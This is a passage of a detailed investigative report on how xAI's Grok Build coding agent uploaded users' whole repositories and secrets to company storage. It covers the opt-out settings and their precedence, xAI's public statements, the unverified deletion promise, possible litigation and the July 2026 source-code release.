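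cereblab concludes that the repository goes up "the same way" with the toggle on or off, which is a little more than the tests can show. The default-settings run used 12 GB of random files on the free allowance, and the opted-out run used a small real project on SuperGrok. Together they prove that opting out did not prevent an upload. They can't show whether xAI handled the two uploads alike afterwards. It may have marked the second as off limits for training, for instance.

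X's help pages, as Penligent summarises them, describe the opt-out as a control over training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They do not promise that input stays on the user's machine. The upload therefore did not break the literal terms of the opt-out, though a user could easily have expected it to stop uploads.

The Hacker News observed that training and transmission had separate controls and that xAI exposed only the training control to users. This is nearly right, although users could also control transmission if they knew which line to add to a file.

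### The /privacy command

Typing /privacy inside Grok Build changes an account setting called codingDataRetentionOptOut, according to Dhravya, a commenter on cereblab's gist who used Claude Code to look into the program. Dhravya was not sure whether the command also changed the server's upload setting.

cereblab tested the command on the network and reported the result on July 14 in a single sentence: /privacy is a retention setting and does not block what the program sends. This fits xAI's own description. As The Hacker News reported it, the company told consumers that the command would disable retention and delete data they had previously synced.

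By July 13, xAI's server had already switched off repository uploads for cereblab's account. If cereblab tested /privacy after that, as seems likely, the command had no repository uploads left to stop. The test would still have shown files being sent over the model channel, but it could not show whether opting out on July 5 would have prevented a user's repository from being uploaded. xAI later stated that it had respected users' choices, but no published capture from before the shutdown confirms or refutes this for /privacy.

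It is also unclear how long the /privacy command had existed. cereblab lists it among xAI's additions after publication, but Gergely read the company's statement as an admission that it had not told users about a "hidden" command, which implies that the command was already there. If it was new, nobody could have used it to opt out before the disclosure, and even if it was old, few people seem to have known about it.

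### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), xAI agrees not to store any code or session data. ZDR applies to a whole team, not to individual keys or projects. The Hacker News reported that it covered enterprise teams and API use, which left /privacy as the control for individual subscribers.

*Enterprise Deployments*, a copy of xAI's documentation last updated on June 16, states that prompts and file contents still travel to xAI's servers under ZDR, as they do without it. The server then handles ZDR requests under a separate identity that skips logging.

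In the same document, xAI promises that it stores no prompts, code or responses "at the inference layer", meaning the systems that run the model. The bucket that held the repositories was outside that layer, so xAI could keep this promise and still store a repository. xAI also makes a broader promise that zero data retention (ZDR) applies when a ZDR team uses Grok Build. Axios reported that on July 13 xAI told customers it never retained "trace and code data" under ZDR, which removed most of the ambiguity.

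The company is the only source for all of this. cereblab tested only consumer logins, and nobody has published a capture of a ZDR team's traffic from before the shutdown. Grok Build may have sent those teams' repositories too and the server discarded them, or it may never have packed them.

*Security*, an FAQ from SpaceXSI (xAI's newest name) last updated on October 10, describes how API customers can check whether ZDR is active by reading a header, a short line of technical information included in every API response. This would catch an administrator's mistake, but the header shows only the account's status, not what xAI has stored.

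According to the FAQ, xAI stores requests and responses from API customers without zero data retention (ZDR) for 30 days by default and does not train on them without explicit permission. It is unclear from the FAQ whether a repository snapshot from Grok Build would have counted as an API request. xAI advises most customers against ZDR because it disables features that depend on stored data.

### Rules about which files the agent may open

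Grok Build can ask for permission before it acts, but according to *Enterprise Deployments*, it automatically approved reading files, listing folders and searching text in every permission mode. This included dontAsk, which otherwise refuses anything the user has not explicitly allowed. To stop the agent from reading a .env file, the user had to write a rule denying access to it.

Such rules apply to particular tools, so a rule against the Read tool may not cover a search with Grep or the shell command "cat", which prints a file's contents. Grok Build also approved "cat" automatically. A careful user would have written a separate rule for each.

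Git's ignore list was not a barrier either. xAI's *Settings* reference page, in a copy from October 25, describes a setting called respect_gitignore that makes the search and read tools skip ignored files but is off by default. The page also describes a stronger block through the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the program. If a user lists patterns such as "**/.env" there, the operating system blocks the program from opening any matching file. The sandbox is also off by default.

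Neither method would have reliably protected a committed file from the repository upload, which did not depend on the model's requests. A sandbox block might have stopped the uploader from opening the .env file, but Git also keeps a copy of every committed version in the project's .git folder, and the block's pattern would not match those copies. This conclusion follows from how Git stores files, but cereblab tested neither case.

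### The switches that worked, and their order

On July 13, commenters under cereblab's gist began collecting settings that acted on the uploads themselves. In the user's configuration file, ~/.grok/config.toml, the relevant lines were:

```
[features]
telemetry = false

[telemetry]
trace_upload = false

[harness]
disable_codebase_upload = true
```

The commenter wetlink tested the settings and found that the last line, which wetlink calls a "hard veto", controlled the repository upload. When wetlink forced uploads on through an environment variable (a value the terminal passes to a program at startup), the program still skipped the repository. Its log recorded the skip and showed no archives added to the upload queue.

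That is the best evidence that any user setting stopped the uploads. But by July 13 xAI's server was sending a flag of the same name, `disable_codebase_upload: true`, to at least some accounts. If wetlink's account received it, the server's flag rather than the local setting could have caused the skip. Repeating the test without the local line would settle this, but wetlink does not mention doing so in the comments. The evidence also comes from the program's own log, with no network capture to confirm it.

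The other two lines controlled the session archive. wetlink first reported that the program ignored both and that only the environment variables GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD and GROK_TELEMETRY_ENABLED worked, but publicly corrected this the same day. Those variables had still been set during the test, and Grok Build gives them priority over the configuration file. After wetlink cleared them, the log showed that uploads were off and that this setting came from the configuration file.

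The corrected order is environment variables first, then the configuration file, then the server's settings. For the session archive it works out like this:

| Environment variable | Configuration file | Server | Session archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | On | Uploaded |
| Not set | Off | On | Not uploaded |
| On | Off | Off | Uploaded |

The first row describes the ordinary user before the shutdown, who had set nothing locally, so xAI's server controlled whether uploads happened. In the third row, an environment variable left over from an earlier set-up overrides the file, even though the user has configured the file correctly. The disable_codebase_upload setting was an exception to this order of precedence because it stayed in effect even when the environment contradicted it.

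Companies had one more layer of settings, a file called requirements.toml. According to *Enterprise Deployments*, users, environment variables and xAI's server cannot override the file's values, and one of its uses is disabling telemetry. Tech Dev Notes archived the same list of layers on June 27, so an administrator with reason to think the telemetry settings mattered could have locked them on every machine before the disclosure. No one has tested whether disable_codebase_upload could also go in that file.

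wetlink warned that environment variables set in a shell wrapper, a small script that starts the program, do nothing when someone starts Grok Build directly. The program also updates itself by default, so xAI could change what a setting does overnight. wetlink therefore published a script to run after each update. It fails unless it sees local settings blocking the upload, because a lack of uploads might only mean that the server had paused them.

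None of these lines affected the model channel. Dhravya read the program slightly differently from wetlink, concluding that the server's trace_upload_enabled setting governed repositories as well as session archives. The safest course in July was to set all three lines. Grok Build separately sent usage events to Mixpanel, an analytics company. One commenter listed a switch for this, mixpanel_enabled, but wetlink's comments don't mention a test of it.

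### What xAI had told users

Someone installing Grok Build in June would have found little about the uploads. cereblab found no description of the repository upload, the queue or the bucket in the installation script and quickstart pages, but said this was not a search of everything xAI had published. The public settings page, archived on June 27 in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/settings.md* (2026), listed no setting for uploads, telemetry or privacy. It covered scrolling speed, keyboard navigation, when the program condenses a long conversation, and two ways of editing files.

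The enterprise documentation was much more detailed, and in one respect more misleading. *Enterprise Deployments* describes six phases of a session, from the user's prompt to the session's end, and includes no repository upload in any of them. Its list of the program's servers, written for network administrators, omits Mixpanel's. The list describes Google's storage service as a fallback for downloading the program, although cereblab saw repository data going there in the 3 GB test. It gives the purpose of xAI's main server as "Inference proxy, settings" and omits storage. Blocking every optional server on the list would still have let most of the uploads through, because they went through xAI's main server, one of the two that Grok Build required.

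wetlink found both telemetry lines in the configuration guide bundled with Grok Build, so anyone who read the guide could have learned that trace uploads existed and how to turn them off. wetlink does not report finding disable_codebase_upload there, or any explanation that the uploads included whole repositories.

xAI's legal documents were broad enough to support an argument that users had agreed. The privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, a university research centre's assessment of the company, covers "prompts and other content you input, such as files". Penligent's summary adds that xAI may use such content to provide, maintain, develop and improve its service. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), from a site that archives companies' terms, documents a clause on training with user content in the version it captured on July 12, the weekend of the disclosure.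 The consumer terms, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *xai terms of service*, grant xAI a perpetual and irrevocable licence to content that users submit. Developers also knew that they were using a cloud service in early beta. On this argument, a repository is one more kind of user content, and a company need not describe each technical route by which such content arrives.

cereblab's reply is that disclosing in general terms that data may improve a model is not the same as documenting this mechanism. The wording of the policy supports the reply. "Content you input" describes a prompt or an attached file well enough. It is a strained description of a file that the user told the agent not to open, or of a password deleted three years earlier. The policy's general opt-out didn't stop the upload either, so even a user who had read the policy and acted on it would have sent the repository.

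The legal question may depend on wording that no court has yet considered in this case. The reply is much the stronger argument on whether users knew. Stanford CRFM had already scored xAI zero on telling users how data from its products is used in training.

Even with full notice, some users could not have consented for everyone affected. Penligent points out that a company may have permission to run its own code through an AI service but no right to send code that belongs to a customer or supplier.

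According to The Stack's headline, Musk said that allowing the uploads "would be appreciated, but your privacy settings are always respected". But the uploads were on by default, so users who had never heard of the relevant setting had not chosen whether to allow them.

### Later changes to the settings

xAI conceded part of this point on July 15, in the statement that Willison quotes. During the early beta, the company explained, it had enabled retention by default for everyone without ZDR. It had since changed this in response to users' feedback.

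Almost two weeks later, on July 28, xAI added a section on Grok Build to its security FAQ, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) records. The section covers ZDR, /privacy and a new consent screen, where the program asks the user to let xAI retain data to improve the product and the model. The FAQ doesn't state which answer, if any, is preselected. It also says users can "disable" code retention in the settings, which seems odd if retention is off by default, though this may refer to people who agreed on the screen and then changed their minds.

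Later the same day xAI changed the /privacy command, which users had until then typed with "opt-in" or "opt-out". According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), the command now opens a settings row called "Coding data, retention, and training", with a single choice to opt in or out. A user therefore cannot let xAI keep sessions for fixing faults without also letting it train on them. For team accounts and ZDR customers the row is locked, and only an administrator can change it, if xAI allows changes at all. The release notes also specify that /privacy does not affect the telemetry or trace_upload settings.

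In the September 1 release, companies can have Grok Build send activity records to a monitoring system they choose, in the standard OpenTelemetry format. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.16* (2026) reports that neither ZDR nor /privacy stops these records from being sent or removes the user's email address from them. Depending on the company's settings, the records can include prompts, the model's replies and the full output of tools. A developer who has opted out with xAI may therefore still be sending copies of code to their employer.

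By late October, xAI's public reference for the configuration file had grown from a short page in June to cover well over a hundred settings, but it did not document trace_upload, the telemetry switch or disable_codebase_upload.

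## How xAI stopped the uploads and what it said about them

On July 13, cereblab ran version 0.2.93 of Grok Build six more times and saw no requests on the storage channel. The program on the Mac was the same one that had sent whole repositories a few days earlier, but xAI had changed the settings that its server sent to it.

### A switch on the server

Grok Build requests a list of settings from xAI's server, at the address /v1/settings, and acts on what comes back. Two of the values explain the change:

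| Setting sent by the server | cereblab's earlier capture | July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| trace_upload_enabled | true | false |
| disable_codebase_upload | Not reported | true |

cereblab credits disable_codebase_upload with stopping the repositories. The six retests can't confirm this, because trace_upload_enabled was off by then too, and Dhravya thought that it also governed repositories. For users the result was the same either way. The session archives stopped too, while the model channel still carried any file the agent opened.

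An installed program can respond to a setting only if it already has code for it, so xAI had built an off switch for repository uploads into version 0.2.93 before cereblab published anything. Software companies often include such a switch with a new feature so that they can turn the feature off quickly if it causes trouble. xAI could therefore have stopped the uploads on any earlier day without writing new code.

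The change also affected other people's accounts. The Hacker News noted Peter Dedene's report that the server returned the same flag to him, and wetlink's check on July 13 showed that the server had turned trace uploads off there too. According to Gergely, Wes Eklund, who had been following the upload code, also saw the uploads stop. cereblab concluded that the switch applied to everyone. That is probably right, but the evidence comes from a handful of accounts, and The Hacker News reported that xAI had not confirmed whether the change covered all users or was permanent.

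A server flag protects users faster than an update because nobody has to install anything, but it is also easier to undo. If xAI set disable_codebase_upload back to false and trace_upload_enabled back to true, version 0.2.93 would presumably start packing repositories for upload again the next time it fetched its settings. The version number and the program's hash would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the change. The server can also identify the account requesting settings, so xAI could in principle turn uploads on for only some users. A developer could rule this out only by using a local setting that overrides the server's or by monitoring network traffic.

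xAI did not remove the upload code straight away. The Hacker News cited a separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which found the code still in the program and only the server's flag holding it back. This was probably Eklund's work, which Gergely describes in similar terms, so the two reports are best counted as one piece of evidence. Leaving the code in for a few days says little about the company's intentions. Taking a component out of a large program is slower and riskier than changing a setting, and an engineer in a hurry would sensibly do the quick thing first.

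Some upload code was still in use weeks later. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026) records that the September 4 release renamed a setting that makes the program wait for uploads, and changed how it finishes sending traces at the end of each turn. By then xAI was asking users for consent to keep their coding data, so the program needed a way to send it. The release notes concern traces and give no sign that whole repositories were being uploaded again. In October, Brethof AI's *Grok Build review* found telemetry off in a test of version 1.0.52 on Linux. That is only mildly reassuring, because telemetry and repository uploads had separate settings in July. No published network capture of a later version repeats cereblab's test on an ordinary signed-in account.

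### What the company said from July 13 to 15

xAI's first public response, on July 13, did not mention the switch. In a post from the @SpaceXAI account, xAI assured customers that it kept nothing from teams with zero data retention (ZDR), and pointed everyone else to /privacy. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, two members of the company's technical staff, repeated these assurances in replies to angry developers.

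Under one of Milich's replies, Musk promised to delete everything uploaded so far. In another post, headed as SpaceX's policy on data retention, he wrote that it was "helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data" and asked users to allow it. This is the closest anyone at the company has come to giving a reason for the uploads.

cereblab objected that xAI was directing people to the wrong control. According to CBINEWS, a Chinese trade news site, cereblab confirmed the effect of the server switch some hours after the company had spoken, and argued that this switch had stopped the uploads whether or not a user had opted out. cereblab added that no developer should have to opt out after every session to keep code off someone else's server, and that the right default was off.

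The complaint about "every session" may be mistaken, since an account setting such as /privacy would normally persist between sessions. The rest of the objection holds, because a developer who read only xAI's post could have run /privacy, seen the uploads stop, and credited the command with a change that xAI had made for other reasons.

xAI issued its longest statement on July 15, when it released the source code. Slashdot reproduces most of the statement from The Register. xAI claimed that Grok Build had fully respected ZDR since its launch. It also claimed that all users "have always had the ability to disable data upload in the CLI", and that when they did so, "this choice was respected". xAI said it had ended default retention as of July 12.

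That date applies to retention. The earliest outside evidence that the program had stopped sending repositories is from July 13. If both dates are exact, the program may have still sent some repositories on July 12, which the server discarded on arrival. It is equally possible that the flag changed on July 12 and no one outside xAI noticed until the next day. The company's two statements don't resolve this, because in neither did it plainly admit that Grok Build had been sending whole repositories or that it had stopped.

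### Whether xAI respected users' choices

The July 15 claim appears to be false, because cereblab captured a git bundle with "Improve the model" turned off. Anyone who turned that setting off expecting it to stop uploads was mistaken.

But xAI referred to a choice "in the CLI", and "Improve the model" is a setting on the grok.com website, so xAI's statement, read literally, refers to a different setting. xAI did not name the setting it meant, and there are two plausible candidates.

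One is /privacy, which xAI had recommended two days earlier. The claim uses the word "upload", but xAI had described the command as a way to disable retention. The claim could still be true if, before the shutdown, opting out through /privacy had made the server return trace_upload_enabled: false for that account, but no published capture shows whether it did.

The other candidate is the configuration file on the user's machine. xAI has a better case here, because wetlink's tests suggest that version 0.2.93 applied the lines in that file that turned uploads off.

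This evidence doesn't fully support the word "always". wetlink tested one version, two months after the launch, and no one has checked whether the May and June releases had the same lines or behaved accordingly. xAI could easily support the claim by publishing the older source code or the configuration guides that came with each release.

On the most generous reading, xAI respected a choice that hardly anyone knew they had. Gergely took the first statement similarly, as the company blaming its users.

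The company also wrote that deleting the retained data would ensure that "every user's preferences are respected". This fits awkwardly with its claim that it had respected them all along. xAI may have meant, though it did not say so, that it was now also protecting people who had never expressed a preference, which would be reasonable.

### What the uploads could have been for

Willison wrote on July 15 that he had seen no official explanation of why the program uploaded whole directories. In his remark about debugging, Musk gave a reason for keeping "some amount of data" but did not mention repositories. The purpose has to be guessed from the names in the program, the form of the data and what happened when the uploads stopped.

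Debugging has the most direct support, from Musk's remark and from the name of the bucket, grok-code-session-traces. A "trace" is a step-by-step record of what a program did, which engineers read later to find out what went wrong. The "before" and "after" archives also suit debugging. If the agent edits a payment page and the tests then fail, an xAI engineer who has only the conversation can see what the agent attempted, but cannot run the task again without the project as it stood before the edit. The "before" archive supplies that project, and comparing it with the "after" archive shows every change the agent made.

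Git history and .env files can help with debugging, so Gergely's view that uploading them is not useful for it in any way is a little too strong. Agents run Git commands, which can fail because of something in the history, and a wrong value in a .env file is a common reason for a program not to start. But the engineer would need the relevant commit or the name of the faulty setting, and almost never a working password. There seems to be even less to debug in a session where the user asked for the word "OK" and received it.

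Training the model would better explain why the uploads included Git history. A record of the user's request and the code before and after the agent's work is an example of a programming task. The next snapshot may show whether the developer kept the agent's change. Git history adds years of changes made by people, often with a short note on the reason for each. In the metadata cereblab captured, the files' addresses in the bucket also included a folder called repo_changes_dedup, so xAI was storing changes to repositories in a form meant to avoid duplicates. That would be useful for training, but just as useful for replaying sessions efficiently.

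The upload ran on an account that had opted out of training, which is evidence against training as its only purpose. A team collecting code just for training would have had an obvious reason to skip such accounts, since using their data would break the company's policy. However, xAI may have planned to filter the data later, or the team that wrote the uploader may not have considered the toggle on the website. No capture can show which explanation is correct.

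Restoring sessions is a third possibility. A developer might start a task on a laptop and want to continue it on another machine. The server would then need the conversation and the state of the project. Several names suggest this purpose. The server's settings included session_registry_enabled, the archives were called session_state, and in the 12 GB session the program tried to update "replicas", but the server returned an error. A git bundle is also a convenient format for rebuilding a project elsewhere. None of this shows that xAI ever offered such a feature with the uploaded repositories, and a user could continue a session on the same machine from local files.

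The evidence for indexing is the weakest. An index helps a coding agent find the right file in a large project faster, and some products use a server to help build one. Gergely explains that Cursor, a coding tool that is now also part of SpaceX, processes the code on the user's machine and turns it into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what the code is about. Cursor sends the embeddings to its server and does not store the code there. Gergely finds it baffling that Grok Build did not use a method its sister company had already worked out. The simpler explanation is that xAI was not building an index. A search index does not need old commits, and a bucket for "session traces" is an odd place to keep one.

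The shutdown is evidence against restoring and indexing as reasons for the uploads. If Grok Build had relied on the uploaded repositories, stopping the uploads overnight should have broken something, but xAI's July statements do not mention any feature that users lost. The shutdown is not evidence against debugging or training, because those uses benefit the company and users would not notice if they stopped.

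xAI most likely collected the data for debugging, training or both. The same archive would work for either, and xAI had good reason to want both, since it was in the first months of a beta and trying to catch up with better-established rivals. Gergely's guess that a few engineers wanted easier debugging would also explain why xAI seems to have given so little thought to passwords.

### How much session data a company can reasonably keep

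Retaining some data is easy to defend, because an agent that edits files and runs commands can fail in ways its developers will never reproduce themselves, and a vague bug report doesn't help them much. Eklund, who described himself to Musk as a huge fan, accepted the need for some trace data to improve the product. He objected to the amount, which extended to entire repositories with sensitive information in them.

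Companies also keep data to catch misuse. Axios compared xAI's case with that of Anthropic, which began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support its safety work, even though it had zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with several business customers. Customers who had been promised zero retention had every right to be annoyed, but they could stop using the models if they objected because, unlike Grok Build's users, they could find out why their data was being kept and for how long.

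Gergely's strongest objection is that xAI never asked developers to opt in and never notified them, which he calls malicious. That charge is hard to reconcile with his guess about a few engineers and their debugging, and carelessness would explain most of what is known. His questions about the company's internal process are more useful. People at xAI designed the uploader, presumably reviewed it, and turned it on by default for consumers. Either none of them objected to collecting other people's passwords, or the company went ahead despite an objection.

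A narrower design would have met most of the need that Musk described. Grok Build could have asked for permission after a failure, shown the user which files it would send, and replaced the values in .env files with placeholders. Asking for consent means accepting refusals, and many people would have said no. xAI would have received fewer traces and probably a poorer sample, which would have been a real drawback for its engineers.

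### No advisory and no count of users

As of early December 2026, no security advisory, count of the people affected, or official explanation of the repository uploads has come to light. xAI's later documentation does not describe what the old versions of Grok Build collected.

xAI could argue that an advisory was the wrong instrument. Companies normally issue one for a vulnerability, a fault that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend, and here the program was doing what xAI had built it to do. But developers needed the same facts that an advisory contains: which versions sent repositories, between which dates, from which kinds of account, and what to do about it. Many businesses also have software that reads published advisories and warns them when an affected program is on their machines. A post on X does not trigger that warning. On July 15 xAI invited researchers to report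 security faults in Grok Build for rewards of $100 to $20,000, as Slashdot notes, so it had a formal way of receiving such information and chose not to use one for giving it out.

No reliable estimate of the scale exists either. Eklund, who was guessing from outside the company, told Musk that xAI's storage "must have petabytes of code repos from us". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or roughly 180,000 uploads the size of the 5.10 GiB one that cereblab interrupted. Most projects are far smaller than cereblab's test repository, and xAI's system was apparently designed to avoid storing the same file twice, so a petabyte would imply a very large number of sessions. xAI could have counted the affected accounts from its own records, ideally before it deleted anything.

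## The promise to delete the uploaded data

Musk promised on July 13 that xAI would delete the data users had uploaded. As of December 5, 2026, there is no known confirmation that the company finished doing so. xAI may well have kept the promise, since deleting data from a storage bucket is easy, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

### What Musk and xAI promised

Axios quoted Musk as promising that "all user data that was uploaded to SpaceXAI before now" would be "completely and utterly deleted". He added that "Zero anything whatsoever will remain" and called the deletion a precautionary measure, but gave no deadline. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) dates the promise to July 14, probably because it was already that date in China when he made it.

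Musk almost certainly meant Grok Build's uploads, including repositories, session archives and the files that the agent sent to the model. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reported that he was replying to Milich about that product. Taken literally, his promise would also cover the photos and documents that people upload to the Grok chatbot.

Two days later the company made a narrower promise in a statement that Willison quotes: "We are deleting all coding data that was previously retained". Musk had promised to delete everything uploaded, whereas this statement covers only what xAI had kept. The two promises are equivalent if xAI had already discarded the rest. But xAI decides what counts as retained coding data, and that category might not include, for example, training examples cut from someone's repository. Read strictly, neither promise covers the usage events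 that Grok Build sent to Mixpanel, since they went to another company.

The July 15 announcement is also inconsistent about whether the deletion was finished. xAI offered users complete privacy "with all retained data deleted", but a few lines later wrote "we are deleting". The first phrase is probably a sales pitch describing how things would stand after the deletion. The deletion was most likely still under way that day, since a company that had finished would have had little reason to use the present tense. Axios is similarly inconsistent, with "wipes" in its headline and "will delete" in the article.

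### No confirmation by December

On July 14, cereblab noted in the gist that the deletion was "not yet confirmed complete". The note was unchanged in a copy from August 25. CBINEWS and Huxiu reported in the week of the disclosure that outsiders could not verify the deletion, and CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* noted that xAI had not said whether it would notify the people affected. No company notice, audit or message to users has become public since.

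xAI could probably have written to those people. It had told them that the /privacy command would delete data they had synced earlier, which is possible only if the company can find one account's data among everyone else's. The same lookup would have given it a list of accounts to contact. Nobody has published a test of that individual deletion either.

The silence is only weak evidence that xAI did not delete the data. Companies often do routine work without announcing it, and a notice in September would have put the affair back in the news. Still, Musk made the promise in public to calm people down, and another post confirming the deletion would have taken little effort.

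News stories in November covered a report by Claroc that 35,578 published apps opened without a login. The report concerned the apps' sharing settings, not the July bucket, so it isn't evidence that the old data leaked. *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) blamed a flaw in Grok Build. Claroc had tested 43,551 addresses, of which 37,571 were live, according to iFeng's *马斯克自家AI暴露自家机密？* (2026). The addresses contained random characters, but services that record internet look-ups can still list them. xAI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them. Twenty-four apps made by staff of xAI and X went offline after Claroc contacted the company on November 8 and 9.

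### How deletion works in Google's cloud

When a customer deletes a file from a Google bucket, the file does not vanish at once. By default, Google's storage service has a "soft delete" period of seven days, during which the customer can restore the file. Google then clears the data from its working systems and waits for its own backups to expire. Its documentation on data deletion gives typical times for these steps. If xAI had deleted everything on July 15, they would have worked out roughly like this:

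| Step | Google's usual timing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| xAI deletes the files | At once | July 15, 2026 |
| xAI loses the ability to restore them | After 7 days | July 22 |
| Google clears its active systems | About two months | Mid to late September |
| Google's backups expire | Within about six months | January 2027 |

So remnants could still be in Google's backups in early December even if xAI did everything right. This is less serious than it sounds, because Google encrypts stored data and a customer has no ordinary way to recover a deleted file after the seven days.

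The customer's settings matter more. xAI could have switched soft delete off or extended it to 90 days. If a bucket keeps earlier versions of its files, an ordinary delete command only hides the current version. A retention rule can also block deletion until a set date. xAI has not published its settings for grok-code-session-traces.

The way xAI stored the data made it easier to delete everyone's than one developer's. Its system apparently stored identical files only once, so to delete one developer's data through /privacy, xAI would have to check whether anyone else's snapshot still used the same copies. It could delete everyone's data without that check by emptying the bucket.

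### Copies outside the bucket

Data copied out of the bucket before July 15 is harder to delete. Musk said xAI kept data for debugging. An engineer debugging a failed session might download the repository, load the trace into another tool, or paste a few lines of the user's code into a bug report. If xAI's staff used the data as Musk described, some of these copies probably exist, and emptying the bucket does not remove them.

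To find them, xAI would need to know who had read which files. Google can log every read from a storage bucket, but this logging is off by default. If xAI had not turned it on before July, the company would have to ask its staff and search its other systems.

Deleting the repositories would not change any model already trained on them or remove any passages it had memorised. Nobody has shown that xAI trained a model on the uploads, but if it did, the dependable remedy is to retrain without them, which is expensive for a large model. Neither Musk nor xAI mentioned models when they promised deletion.

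American regulators have sometimes insisted on this step. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

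### What evidence would satisfy an outsider

Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere. xAI could nevertheless offer much better evidence than it has.

The easiest way for xAI to support its promise would be to publish a detailed statement giving the date of the deletion, the buckets involved, the number of files and accounts, any copies found elsewhere, and anything the company kept and why. Outsiders would still have to take xAI's word, but a former employee could contradict a specific claim, and the FTC could treat a false one as deception. The phrase "zero anything whatsoever" is so broad that it is hard to check against any particular fact.

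xAI could support such a statement with logs. Google automatically records when a customer deletes a whole bucket or changes its settings, and keeps those records for 400 days. If xAI deleted the bucket in mid-July 2026, it should be able to show an auditor the record until August 2027. Deletions of individual files appear only in fuller logs that a customer has to turn on.

An auditor with access to xAI's storage could also search for the two test bundles that cereblab captured, without reading anyone else's code, because cereblab published their hashes. Finding either bundle would show that the deletion was incomplete. Finding neither would be some evidence that it was complete, but not proof, because xAI knows about these bundles and could have removed them first. A better test would also search for files from volunteers whose names xAI did not know in advance. The auditor would still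 see only the systems that xAI chose to open.

Deletion would be easier to verify if xAI had encrypted the bucket with a key it controlled, an option Google offers, but it is not known whether xAI did so. Destroying the key would make every copy still encrypted with it unreadable, including those in Google's backups, so the auditor would mainly have to check that the key was destroyed. This would not affect copies that engineers had already downloaded.

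Individual users in the European Union can ask a company whether it holds personal data about them and request a copy, and the company must normally answer within a month. A repository nearly always contains personal data, because Git records a name and email address with each commit. If xAI answered that it held nothing, users would again have to take its word, though a false answer would break the law.

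### Lawsuits, regulators and the duty to keep evidence

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit, regulatory inquiry or breach notice over the repository uploads is publicly known. xAI and its parent face several other cases about data and Grok, which someone doing a quick search could confuse with this affair.

Austin Skaggs filed a proposed class action in California on May 14, the day Grok Build came out, but it alleges that the chatbot shared users' data with third parties, according to Top Class Actions (2026). Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* covers a proposed class action in Illinois over photos of faces. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over Grok's sexual images of real people (Stanciuc, 2026).

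SpaceX had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs by August 4, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). Swift mentions privacy litigation in a federal court in California, which may be Skaggs's case, but not Grok Build. August 4 was only three weeks after the disclosure, and plaintiffs often take longer than that to file.

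The lack of breach notices is unsurprising. Laws that require them mostly cover data that reaches someone who was not supposed to have it, such as a hacker, whereas xAI had built Grok Build to collect these files. The duty to notify may instead fall on xAI's users. If an employee ran the program on a project that contained customer records, the employer may have had to tell those customers or a regulator, depending on its contracts and the country's laws.

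The possibility of a lawsuit would also complicate the deletion. In American courts, a company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee being sued, even before anyone files a suit. By July 14, developers were furious and Axios was reporting the story, so xAI's lawyers could hardly have ruled out a suit. The stored repositories would have been the best evidence of what the company took.

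Federal judges can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. They reserve the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, for parties that meant to deprive the other side of it. A plaintiff would struggle to prove that intent, because xAI announced the deletion publicly to reassure its users. Even so, the risk of penalties might have led a careful lawyer to delay the deletion or keep a sealed copy, either of which would conflict with Musk's promise.

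Skaggs's case is another reason not to take Musk's promise to delete "all user data" literally. The case was already pending, so xAI had to keep any chatbot data relevant to it, and deleting everything would have destroyed evidence.

Courts sometimes put preserving evidence ahead of privacy. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times wanted them for a copyright case. A similar order about Grok Build would have stopped xAI from finishing the deletion while the order was in force.

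xAI could have met most of both demands by deleting the contents and keeping an inventory of accounts, upload dates, file names and hashes. A developer could then prove that xAI had received a particular repository, although nobody at the company would still have the code. File names can be sensitive too, so xAI would have had to guard the list. If it deleted the inventory as well, as Musk's words would require, many users have lost their best chance of finding out what it took from them.

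## What the published source code shows

xAI published Grok Build's source code on July 15, 2026. At least part of the upload code in that version no longer worked. The source doesn't show what earlier versions did, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it matches the program people download from xAI. Outsiders also cannot check whether xAI deleted the uploads.

### How the release came about

Musk answered Sam Altman's jibe about open source on July 14 by promising to publish the code. According to Huxiu's *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026), Musk said the company would first audit the code for security holes and that publishing it would increase trust in the product.

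The code came out the next day, which left very little time to audit such a large program, even with AI doing most of the reading. xAI has not published any findings. The audit may have been mainly a search for the company's own passwords and keys, the most urgent things to catch before making a private repository public. Gergely thinks the team prepared the release in a couple of hours.

xAI gave different reasons for the release in different places. On X, it presented the open code as part of its new privacy measures. The announcement on its website, SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), has nothing about the uploads. There the company called publication the most direct route to a "robust and reliable harness", meaning the program that surrounds the model, and recommended the source as a reference for people who write extensions.

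In skp1995's thread *Grok Build is open source* on Hacker News, a discussion site unrelated to the security publication The Hacker News, a commenter suggested a commercial motive for the release, arguing that companies trailing in AI give away whatever protects the leaders. Another user replied that Codex had been open from the start and that xAI was reacting to the uploads. The timing favours the reply, since xAI had kept the code closed for two months and released it within days of cereblab's analysis.

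### What the licence permits

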